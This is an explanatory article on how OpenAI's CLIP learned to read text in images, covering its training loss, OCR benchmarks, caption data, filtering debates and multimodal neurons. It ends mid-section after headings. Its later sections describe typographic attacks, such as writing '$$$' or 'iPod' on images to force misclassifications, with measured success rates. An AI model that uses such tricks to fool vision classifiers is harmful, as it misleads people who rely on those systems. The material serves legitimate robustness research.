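# How CLIP learned to read text in images

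## What CLIP is and how well it reads

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model, released by OpenAI in 2021, that computes how well a picture and a piece of text match. This is enough to sort photographs into categories or search images by description, and language models that accept pictures now commonly use CLIP or one of its successors to process them. OpenAI trained CLIP only to match pictures with their captions, but it also learned to recognise words inside pictures, such as the lettering on a sign or a sentence typed on a blank background. Optical character recognition (OCR) systems, which turn text in an image into machine-readable characters, normally need training images whose text somebody has transcribed. CLIP had no such transcriptions, although some captions repeat words visible in their pictures.

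### Architecture, loss and zero-shot classification

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which is built from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into another embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales every embedding to a vector of length one, so multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results gives the cosine of the angle between them. A higher cosine means a better match.

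The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The image encoder is a ResNet in five of the nine CLIP models and a vision transformer in the other four. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them by attention. The models are named after their image encoders, so ViT-B/32 is a base-sized vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and RN50x64 is a ResNet-50 enlarged to use roughly 64 times the computation.

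The training data were 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. At each step the two encoders process a batch of *N* = 32,768 pairs, and CLIP compares every image in the batch with every caption. Writing *x<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of image *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of its caption, the loss that training reduces is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

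The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*. The factor *s* increases the differences between cosines, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters, up to a maximum of 100. Lowering the loss pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, which is why researchers call the method contrastive pretraining. The formula has no terms specific to objects or letters, so CLIP can lower the loss by using any property of a picture that helps to pick out its caption from the 32,767 others, which can include writing in the picture.

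After training, CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images for a task it has never seen, with no further examples. The user writes one description per category, the text encoder embeds the descriptions, and CLIP picks the category whose description is closest to the image. Suppose the picture shows a sentence from a film review, and its cosine is 0.250 with "a positive review of a movie" and 0.237 with "a negative review of a movie". Multiplied by 100, these become 25.0 and 23.7. The difference is 1.3, and *e*<sup>1.3</sup> is about 3.67, so the first description gets a probability of 3.67/4.67, or about 79%, and the second gets 21%. A cosine difference of only 0.013 is therefore enough for a fairly confident answer. I made up these cosines, but they are realistic. For one randomly chosen review, Radford and colleagues show CLIP giving 78.21% to the correct label.

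### Five tests of reading

Early in development, Radford and colleagues noticed that CLIP had begun to learn a primitive form of OCR, which they had not set out to teach it. This ability seemed to improve steadily as the project went on, and they later measured it on five datasets. The zero-shot scores below are for their best vision transformer, ViT-L/14 with input images 336 pixels wide.

CLIP correctly identified 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, where guessing among the ten options would get 10%. That is a poor result for a very easy test. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, reports human accuracy of 99.75%, and even logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, reaches 92.5%. Unlike CLIP, the regression learned from labelled digits, and the team found hardly any similar images in CLIP's training data. Still, a system that could read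 in the ordinary sense would recognise handwritten digits easily.

CLIP did worse on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, where it had to identify the whole number and did so 51.0% of the time. In one random example, the house number was 158, and CLIP had to choose among 2,000 numbers, each in a description like *a street sign of the number: "1157"*. Its five highest-ranked answers were 1157, 1165, 1164, 1155 and 1364, which share digits with 158 but are one digit too long. The right answer ranked 83rd. Radford and colleagues thought that repeated characters, blur and low resolution all contributed to CLIP's difficulty with this test.

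CLIP did better on words, identifying 90.0% of those in IIIT5K, a set of single words cropped out of larger images. However, the test supplies a list of 1,000 candidate words, which makes it much easier than transcription. To choose "hotel" from a list, a model needs only enough of the letters, or of the word's overall shape, to rule out the other entries. An ordinary OCR engine has to produce the word without a list. CLIP cannot do this because it cannot generate text and can only score text it is given.

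The two remaining tests require a judgement that depends on what the words mean. In Hateful Memes, CLIP has to separate hateful memes from harmless ones by comparing each picture with descriptions such as "a meme" and "a hatespeech meme". The score is ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme is rated more hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. CLIP's 63.3 is modest, and it is weak evidence of reading because the photograph alone may show whether a meme is hateful.

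Rendered SST2 removes that problem because its images contain only text. Radford and colleagues made it by printing film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in black on white images of 448 by 448 pixels. A classifier must decide whether each review is positive or negative, so guessing gives about 50%. CLIP's zero-shot score was 67.9%. It didn't need to read whole sentences to reach that score, since spotting a word like "dull" or "wonderful" would often be enough.

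Researchers can also test this ability with a linear probe, in which they freeze the model and train a simple classifier on its internal features for labelled images. On Rendered SST2 the probe reached 80.5%. A baseline that had the actual text and averaged its word vectors, ignoring word order, got 80.0%. So CLIP's features for a picture of a sentence are about as useful for judging sentiment as the sentence's averaged word vectors. The best language models of the time did much better, scoring 97.5% on the typed text.

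The same probe on 56 other vision models scored at most 59.0%. Zero-shot CLIP, which used no labelled reviews, beat all of those supervised probes. It also beat them on Hateful Memes, where the best of them scored 58.6. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that CLIP had learned something other vision models of 2021 lacked. MNIST can't show this difference, because probes on models that cannot read sentences also score 97% or 98% there.

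CLIP's ability to read apparently did not depend on its contrastive loss. Radford and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on CLIP's data to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Its probe scored 76.8% on Rendered SST2, compared with 72.6% for the contrastive ResNet-50. The training data look more important. VirTex, a captioning model of similar design trained on about a thousandth as much data, scored 55.8%. However, its captions differed from CLIP's in kind as well as in number.

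Part of the gap between 67.9% and 80.5% comes from training the probe on 7,792 labelled sentences. For the vision transformers, the probe also uses features from just before the final projection into the space that images and captions share, so it may have access to information that the projection discards. In a footnote, OpenAI called zero-shot OCR "mixed" but the underlying representation "quite useful".

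### Model size, patches and resolution

All nine models learned from the same data, and they differ widely in how well they read. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects, for comparison. (The paper's full results list 88.3 for the largest transformer on MNIST, a tenth of a point below the figure in its OCR analysis.)

| Model | Input width (pixels) | MNIST, zero-shot | Rendered SST2, zero-shot | Rendered SST2, linear probe | ImageNet, zero-shot |
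|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 66.6 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 59.6 |
| RN101 | 224 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 | 62.2 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 75.2 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 65.8 |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 90.8 | 70.7 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 56.0 | 59.8 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 87.2 | 64.0 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 336 | 88.3 | 67.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |

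Bigger models mostly read better, but the improvement is uneven. On MNIST, ResNet-101 scores seven points lower than the smaller ResNet-50, while ViT-L/14 scores 31 points higher than ViT-B/16. RN50x64 reads best of the models in the table, although both large transformers recognise objects better. Its input images are 448 pixels wide, the same size as the Rendered SST2 images. A model with a 224-pixel input receives each sentence at half its original width and height, so one ViT-B/32 patch covers a square 64 pixels wide in the original, which may hold several letters.

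The team enlarged the ResNets in width, depth and input size at once, so their gains cannot all be attributed to resolution. The two versions of ViT-L/14 make a cleaner comparison. Raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels added 3.9 points to the zero-shot score on Rendered SST2 but did not improve the probe score. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, raised the probe score by almost five points but left the zero-shot score unchanged. Evidently a model can gain information about text that zero-shot classification with the two written descriptions does not use.

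Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of those descriptions, and the effect is large on MNIST. ViT-B/32 scored 51.9% in 2021. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 69.6% for OpenAI's pretrained ViT-B/32. *MYOPIA* (2026) reports 21.6% for a CLIP of the same design, or 32.7% with a descriptive sentence for each digit. Differences of a few points between models on MNIST therefore mean little. Rendered SST2 looks steadier, at least for ViT-B/32, which scored 59.6% in the original paper and 60.7% in a later measurement.

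### Is the ability emergent?

CLIP's ability to read is emergent in the sense that nobody trained for it. Researchers who study large language models often use the word more strictly, for an ability that weaker models lack and that appears abruptly past some threshold. The nine models of 2021 show no such threshold. Even the weakest scores above chance on both tests in the table, and the scores rise in irregular steps.

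A jump does appear earlier, within a single training run. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/16 CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a public collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, and saved each model at 32 points during training. To test the models, they made 3,000 sets, each with a caption, a generated photograph-like image of what it describes, and an image with the caption written in it. They then gave the model each image of writing and counted how often it ranked the right caption first among the candidates. Accuracy on ImageNet rose gradually from the start, but reading accuracy stayed near zero until the model had seen about 200 million samples, then rose sharply. The jump came at about the same point whether the run was to last for 256 million samples or 1.28 billion.

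Park and colleagues also tested 114 public models of varied design and training data. Reading appeared abruptly in these as well, at around 40% accuracy on ImageNet. This would explain why the 2021 table shows no threshold. OpenAI's least accurate model scores 59.6% on ImageNet, so all nine would already be past the jump. They were also trained on 12.8 billion samples (32 passes through 400 million pairs), far more than 200 million, which is half of one pass.

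Reading probably does start late, even if the measure makes the jump look steeper than it is. The measure counts only first place, so slow improvement doesn't show until the right captions begin to overtake their rivals, and then many do so at once. But zero-shot ImageNet accuracy also counts only first place, among 1,000 categories, and it rose smoothly in the same runs.

The skill that appears at the jump is limited. Park and colleagues also tested whether an image of a written caption lies close to the picture that the caption describes. The right picture came first less than 10% of the time with the ViT-B/16 models and about 20% of the time with a larger model. The right caption came first more than 70% of the time with the ViT-B/16 models. They suspect that the models partly match word patterns without understanding the sentence. They also give a milder explanation, which is that the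 training loss never compares one image with another, so nothing directly trains the model to place the two images close together. CLIP models don't automatically learn to judge the sentiment of text either. *SuperCLIP* (2025), which proposes adding a classification task to the training, lists two ordinary CLIP baselines at 50.0% and 53.5% on the sentiment test Rendered SST2. The first figure is chance and the second is close to it, although both models do far better than chance on MNIST.

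### Reading by newer encoders

Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is among the most widely used successors to CLIP. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's loss with one that trains the model to decide separately, for every combination of image and caption in a batch, whether the two match. During training they also attached a decoder that writes captions from the image features, which earlier work had found to improve OCR, and they removed it before release. One variant keeps a picture's original proportions instead of squeezing it into a square, which would distort the letters. On most of their retrieval tests, which included documents, screenshots and text in photographs, this variant beat the standard one, especially at low resolution.

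Researchers now have better tests than Rendered SST2 for comparing such encoders. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning, turned each sentence into an image, and checked whether the similarities between the image embeddings ranked the pairs as people had. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement. The test doesn't use the text encoder, so the scores don't depend on how descriptions are worded. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 2021 scored 64.5, and the best CLIP-type encoder among the leading models, one of the EVA-CLIP series, scored modestly higher, at 72.0.

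The differences are larger on documents, and resolution explains much of them. Xiao and colleagues tested the base-sized version of the original SigLIP at several input sizes. Going from 224 to 512 pixels doubled its score for finding the right document page, from 26.2 to 52.1, but raised its score on single sentences only from 64.3 to 67.7. A short sentence in large type is already legible at 224 pixels, while a page of small print isn't.

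SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) connects encoders to language models and scores their answers to questions about images. SigLIP 2 encoders take the top nine places in its ranking. With a 400-million-parameter encoder, increasing the input from 224 to 384 pixels raised the score on questions about scanned documents from 15.7 to 24.6, and on questions about text in photographs from 37.6 to 46.6. At 512 pixels, with slightly larger patches, the scores were 26.2 and 47.8. At 384 pixels, a billion-parameter encoder did no better than the smaller one on documents but scored almost four points higher on photographs.

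Size alone seems to do even less for MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of CLIP. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) tested encoders with one to seven billion parameters, each trained on two billion images. All scored between 52 and 55 on text in photographs and 25 or 26 on documents, and the largest did no better than the smallest. These scores measure an encoder and a language model together, so they don't measure reading alone. They are still informative about the encoder, because Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of over 99% between their sentence test and the results of such combined systems on reading tasks.

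The models that read text best in Xiao and colleagues' comparison were embedding models built from complete multimodal language models, which learn to generate text as well as match it. Voyage-multimodal-3, a commercial model, scored 81.8 on sentences and 71.1 on documents, and the openly available E5-V scored 79.3 and 62.7. The strongest SigLIP encoder scored 68.0 and 56.4. That encoder was still much better at zero-shot classification, CLIP's original speciality, averaging 70.8% against 58.2% for Voyage's model and 50.0% for E5-V.

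## Why training on captions taught CLIP to read

CLIP learned to read because reading helped it match pictures with captions. Many images on the web contain writing, and many captions repeat some of it. A shop's picture of a book shows the title and author, and the caption usually gives both. An image encoder that recognises even one of those words will pick the right caption more often, so training strengthens the features that recognise them.

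### How the loss favours reading

Suppose a batch contains a plain cover of *Dracula* and three captions: "Dracula by Bram Stoker", "Emma by Jane Austen" and "Middlemarch by George Eliot". An encoder that recognises only a book cover gives all three the same cosine, say 0.25. Each caption then gets a probability of one third, and the image adds log 3, or 1.10, to its half of the loss. Now suppose the encoder also recognises the word "Dracula", which raises the cosine with the right caption to 0.28. The difference of 0.03 becomes 3 when multiplied by 100, and *e*<sup>3</sup> is about 20.1. The right caption now gets a probability of 20.1/22.1, or 91%, and the image adds only 0.09.

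The encoder could also match the cover to its caption by recognizing only "Stoker" or the rough shape of a seven-letter word beginning with D. But a real batch has 32,768 captions, many of them for other book covers, so recognizing the text more precisely helps it find the right one.

When a word appears in both an image and its caption, the text encoder gets typed characters, converted to lower case and split into common chunks, while the image encoder gets pixels. Lowering the loss moves the embedding of the printed word towards that of the typed one, whatever the typeface. CLIP had no OCR labels giving the word's location or letters, but the caption provided implicit supervision for reading because it worked as a partial and unreliable transcription.

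### How often captions repeat the writing

OpenAI never released its training pairs, so outsiders can't count how many of its captions do this. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that most attempts to reproduce CLIP use open collections instead, most commonly LAION. LAION's English part, LAION-2B, contains about two billion pairs.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition model over LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of the images. Of the caption words, 15.4% also appeared in the image, or 30.5% counting near matches to allow for recognition errors. A third of the image-caption pairs had a parrot caption, one that repeats at least one word from its image. That count is generous, since a shared "the" or "by" is enough. One example is "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", for a picture of a bag with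 the first five words printed on it.

A smaller study better shows how much the writing matters. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and judged that in 20.7% of them, only the writing connected the image to its caption. In another 19.1%, both the writing and the rest of the picture matched the caption. At the 20.7% rate, a batch of the size OpenAI used would include about 6,800 images that an encoder could match reliably only by reading.

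LAION is an imperfect substitute for OpenAI's data, however, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to select the pairs. They kept a pair only if CLIP gave its image and caption a cosine similarity of about 0.28 or more, and CLIP, which could already read, tends to score parrot captions highly. Captions repeat text from the image less often in CC12M, a collection of web images whose makers selected pairs with rules instead of CLIP. Lin and colleagues found text in 37.1% of its images, and 6.2% of its caption words appeared in the image (16.8% with near matches).

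To collect CLIP's training data, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI searched the web for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, which presumably brought in many films, books and brands whose names appear in their pictures. Parrot captions were therefore probably common in OpenAI's data, though perhaps less so than in LAION, because OpenAI couldn't have used a finished CLIP to select the data.

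### What happens without the repeated words

To find out how much CLIP relies on writing, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION images and used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure each image's cosine similarity to its original caption before and after. Images with text started with a mean of 0.336, compared with 0.322 for images without any. Painting over only the words shared with the caption lowered the mean to 0.299, and painting over all the text lowered it to 0.297, so nearly the whole drop came from the shared words. As a control, they painted over areas where other images had such words, which lowered the mean only to 0.334.

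The difference of 0.035 between the shared-word result and its control matters because CLIP multiplies cosines by up to 100. At a multiplier of 100, losing 0.035 would cut the odds in favour of the right caption by a factor of about 30 if a rival caption's cosine stayed the same. Some images scored higher once the text was removed, because the words, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, had nothing to do with the caption.

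These measurements show that CLIP uses the writing in images. To find out how it learned to, the team trained new models on subsets of LAION-2B. A base-sized vision transformer trained on 12 million random image-caption pairs scored 31.4% on ImageNet. The same architecture scored 37.0% when trained on 12 million images without text, and 12.9% when every image contained text. The models trained on images with text were the best at matching a picture of a single word to the same word given as text.

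The harm to object recognition came mostly from captions that repeated text in the images. When a model can match most images to their captions by reading, training does little to teach it what objects look like. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million images that all contained text, but whose captions repeated none of it, scored 19.3% on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% scored by a model trained on random pairs. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, the score fell to 3.1%.

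The team's measure of reading in these CLIP models is weak, though. It is the average cosine between pictures of words and the same words as typed text, with no comparison to wrong words, and cosines from separately trained models aren't necessarily on the same scale. Their experiments with BLIP are more convincing. BLIP is a related model that learns both to match captions to images and to write them. The team trained it on subsets of 3 million pairs, then fine-tuned each version on two tasks that require reading (TextVQA and TextCaps) and two that don't (VQAv2 and COCO). The table gives accuracy on questions about images for VQAv2 and TextVQA, and the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first for COCO and TextCaps.

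| Training pairs | VQAv2 | TextVQA | COCO | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1 | 15.4 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| No text in images | 71.2 | 13.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| Text in every image | 68.9 | 19.1 | 42.9 | 70.1 |
| Text in every image, captions repeat none of it | 71.1 | 14.0 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 67.4 | 19.3 | 37.8 | 67.3 |

The fourth row comes closest to testing the explanation directly. Every image used to train these models contained writing, yet they read only slightly better than models trained on images with none. To read much better, models also needed captions that repeated the writing. But more repetition did not keep helping. When captions consisted entirely of words from the image, TextVQA accuracy was 18.5%. Lin and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in their CLIP models, and suggest that models learn less from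 captions with so much repetition because those captions are shorter.

### The evidence in OpenAI's paper

Radford and colleagues had already linked CLIP's ability to read to its training data. Digitally rendered text is common in that data, which fits CLIP's better results on Rendered SST2. Searches of the data by meaning and by near-identical appearance found almost no images like MNIST's handwritten digits.

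Missing data can't fully explain the weak MNIST score, because the nine CLIP models were trained on the same data and their scores on this test still varied widely. Linear probes on their features reached 98% or 99%, so the encoders could tell the digits apart. But the models didn't reliably connect a handwritten 7 with a description such as *a photo of the number: "7"*, and captioned pictures of handwriting might have taught them to.

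The paper's captioning ResNet-50 and its contrastive counterpart were trained on the same image-text pairs for the same number of passes, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The captioning model scored about four points higher on Rendered SST2, but on ImageNet it scored 65.2% and the contrastive model 73.3%. The comparison includes only one model of each kind and one test of reading.

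Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, compared the two methods more carefully by training both kinds of model on the same billion pairs with roughly equal computation. They then froze the image encoders and trained a new decoder to answer questions about images. On OCR-VQA, which asks about book covers, the base-sized captioning encoder scored 62.2% and the contrastive one 56.5%. With large encoders, the scores were 65.6% and 61.3%. This is probably because a captioning model must produce every word in the image that the caption repeats, whereas a contrastive model only needs to recognise enough to rule out the other captions. In *OpenVision 2* (2025), an encoder trained by captioning alone, on machine-written captions, scored 59.0 on TextVQA, slightly above the earlier OpenVision model's 57.7.

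VirTex, the captioning model trained on far less data, did practically no better on Rendered SST2 than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels (55.5%), so it apparently learned nothing useful about written sentences. But it was trained on COCO captions, which people wrote to describe photographs. *TextCaps* (2020) estimates that only 2.7% of COCO captions mention text in the image, with fewer than 350 different words in all, mostly common ones such as "stop". The VirTex result therefore doesn't show whether a hundred million more captions of the same kind would have taught it to read. The LAION experiments are better evidence because they changed the kind of caption while keeping the number of pairs fixed.

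### Learning about text without captions

Even without captions, an encoder can learn features that are useful for reading. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* compares CLIP with DINOv2, which uses no captions and trains an encoder to produce consistent features for different views of the same image. The researchers trained both on the two billion images of the MetaCLIP dataset, 50.3% of which contain text. They then attached each encoder to a language model and averaged its scores on four tests of reading text, charts and documents.

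With two billion parameters, CLIP scored 36.1 and the caption-free encoder 26.8. Training the caption-free encoder only on the images with text raised its score to 33.2. Training it only on charts, tables and documents, which make up 1.3% of the collection, raised it to 40.4, higher than CLIP. But CLIP was trained on the unfiltered collection, so the comparison doesn't show that captions are useless for learning to read.

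This differs from the BLIP result, where writing in the images helped little unless the captions repeated it, probably because the two training methods reward different things. A model that learns from captions gains little by representing writing that the captions ignore. DINOv2 has to represent the image itself, including any letters. But its features are not connected to words until someone trains a language model to interpret them, so it cannot do zero-shot classification as CLIP can.

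### Should developers filter out these pairs?

Maini and colleagues argue that developers should discard pairs whose caption matches only the text in the image, because they waste training that could teach the model about objects. Their method, T-MARS, covers the text in each image with the average colour around it, uses an existing CLIP to compare the covered image with the caption, and discards the pairs that match poorly. The new model then trains on the remaining pairs, with the text uncovered. In a sample of 500 pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 linked only by text, about half of those linked by both text and picture, and a third of those with no text in the image.

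They tested T-MARS on *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark that fixes the training procedure and compares ways of choosing training pairs from a shared pool. With a pool of 128 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 17.6% without filtering, 27.3% when they kept the pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and 33.0% with T-MARS. *Less is More* (2023) reports a smaller gain, from 68.2% to 70.8%, after a change that both enlarged the training set and removed images with text. The resulting model was also much harder to mislead with written words.

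The evidence that text-only pairs do active harm is weaker. Maini and colleagues found that adding them to a small training set lowered accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled pairs. But they made the text-only pairs by printing captions on unrelated pictures, so each one was a mislabelled pair with writing added, unlike a book cover.

The gain also depends on the dataset. When Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs from LAION, using only images without text raised ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 22.8%. On CC12M, the same change made no real difference (20.5% and 20.6%). Part of the gain on LAION may therefore come from undoing a preference for parrot captions that was introduced when LAION's makers used CLIP to select pairs.

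The supporters of filtering measured its benefits mainly on object recognition and on finding photographs by description. The only reading test Maini and colleagues list is SVHN, a set of house numbers, and they report it only as part of an average. *DataComp* warns that ImageNet accuracy closely tracks the average over all its tasks but is negatively correlated with performance on some of them. In the BLIP table, removing images with text improved COCO retrieval by one point and VQAv2 hardly at all, but lowered TextCaps retrieval from 56.3% to 31.8%.

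Models trained on data filtered for object recognition can still learn to read. The DataComp team built DataComp-1B by keeping pairs that had high CLIP scores and images similar to ImageNet's, and the models that Park and colleagues trained on it learned to recognise written captions. Selection by CLIP score probably helped, because it favours parrot captions. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) still describes scoring pairs with a pretrained model such as OpenAI's CLIP as a popular way to filter data.

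For an encoder that will be used with a language model, the more recent evidence supports keeping images that contain text in the training data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, training only on images with text left the caption-free encoder's score on general questions almost unchanged, at 73.0 compared with 72.8, and lowered its score on tests of visual detail by less than a point. Training only on charts and documents lowered the score on general questions by two points. The study did not train CLIP on the same filtered sets, so the best proportion of images with text for a model that learns from captions remains unknown.

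## Neurons that respond to written words, and the attacks that exploit them

Training on captions brings CLIP's embedding of a word shown in an image close to its embedding of the same word entered as text. It can also bring the word close to pictures of the thing it names, and some units in CLIP's image encoder respond to both the written word and the pictures. OpenAI researchers described these units, which they called multimodal neurons, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), two months after the company announced CLIP. When the team found that CLIP used text in images to classify them, Alec Radford, who developed the model, suggested trying to fool it with misleading words. Researchers now call this a typographic attack.

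### How the team studied the neurons

Goh and colleagues mostly studied RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet, but they found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size. A neuron here is one of the 2,560 channels in the last convolutional layer, and its activation measures how strongly the feature it detects appears in the image.

The researchers used three methods to find out what a neuron detects. The first was feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until the image strongly activates the neuron. They could steer the image towards a theme, such as faces or text, to see the different kinds of image that activate the same neuron. They also searched a large collection for the images that activated the neuron most. Finally, they turned English dictionary words into pictures and recorded which ones activated it most. This last method tests reading most directly,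 because each picture contains only a word.

The best-known result is the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". The team compared it with a neuron that neuroscientists found in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. By contrast, a face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

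The team sampled 50 neurons from this layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense individually, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. These judgements rest mainly on what activates each neuron most strongly. Weaker activations are far more common and can come from different content. One neuron for an African region responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations came mostly from pictures of people.

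### Spelling, meaning and language

Some neurons respond to spelling. The "-ing" detector's activation depends roughly on how many letters one would have to change, add or remove to turn the text into "ing", and it works across font sizes and on rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read. Other neurons respond to several concepts related only by spelling. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

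Pictures of related words also produce similar activations. To show this, the team had to subtract the average activations for pictures of 10,000 English words, because any two pictures of black letters on a white background produce similar activations. Before the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Those of "Xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". The activations evidently reflected both what the words mean and how they look. CLIP had also learned prejudices. Even after the subtraction, "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", more than with any other word that did not contain "terror".

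OpenAI had filtered CLIP's training data to be in English, yet a "positivity" neuron responded to images of the words "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The team found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. CLIP could still recognise the script, so Chinese characters activated neurons associated with the region, but not neurons for what the characters meant.

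Goh and colleagues offered two explanations but tested neither. More text in other Latin-script languages may have passed the filter, or a model that has learned the alphabet may need less data to learn another language that uses it. Newer models still depend heavily on the scripts in their training data. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues tested current OCR and vision-language models on more than 100 scripts and found that most work well on fewer than ten, and the best on fewer than thirty.

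### How a word can stand in for an object

A neuron that responds to both a word and an object passes on the same signal for either. If one ignores where things are in the image, CLIP's score for an image and a description is approximately

$$\text{score}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where *x*<sub>img</sub> lists the activations of the neurons, *x*<sub>text</sub> is the text embedding and *W* is a matrix of learned numbers. Multiplying *W* by *x*<sub>text</sub> gives each neuron a weight for that description. The score depends on how active a neuron is, and not on whether an object or a word activated it.

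A linear probe works much the same way, except that its weights come from labelled photographs. Goh and colleagues trained one for ImageNet that used only three neurons per category on average, and the correct category was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time. With so few neurons per category, a single misleading activation can strongly affect the probe's answer.

OpenAI illustrated this with a finance neuron, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Suppose a probe's score for "piggy bank" is twice the activation of the finance neuron plus the activation of a neuron for toys. A photograph of a poodle activates neither neuron, so its "piggy bank" score is 0, while its "poodle" score is, say, 8. If writing "$$$" across the photograph raises the finance neuron's activation to 5, the "piggy bank" score rises to 10 and exceeds the "poodle" score, even though the dog is still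 clearly visible.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at the same eight positions in each, and classified them with a linear probe. The probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before they added any text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the target category.

| Added text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
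|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates don't apply to every word, because the team selected words that worked. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by examining which text activated particular neurons, and "shark" by searching ImageNet's short category names. The attacks also used eight copies of a word, which are easy to notice.

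The attack also worked with handwriting. When the team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Most earlier attacks on image classifiers required a program to compute small pixel changes or design a special sticker, but OpenAI pointed out that this one needs only pen and paper.

### The Stroop comparison

Goh and colleagues compared these errors with the Stroop effect in people. People take longer and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue than when the word and ink match. CLIP cannot take longer over a harder image, but it had a very high error rate when the team had it classify such images by colour.

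*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with ten colour words, each printed in ten ink colours. For the 90 images in which the word and ink disagreed, CLIP chose the correct sentence about the word (such as "The text says red") 97.8% of the time, but the correct sentence about the ink only 20.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. SigLIP 2 was right about the word every time and about the ink only 5% or 6% of the time.

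CLIP can identify the ink colour when there is no competing word. When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled strings such as "GRIV", about 78% of its answers matched the ink. Reducing the contrast until the letters became hard to read also shifted its answers from the word towards the ink.

The comparison with people is imperfect because people know from the instructions that the written word is irrelevant, while CLIP has only a list of sentences. "The text is written in blue color" contains the word "blue", so it is a plausible caption for any picture in which the word "blue" appears. Part of the error may therefore come from how CLIP answers questions rather than from a failure to represent the colour.

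### Do the neurons cause the errors?

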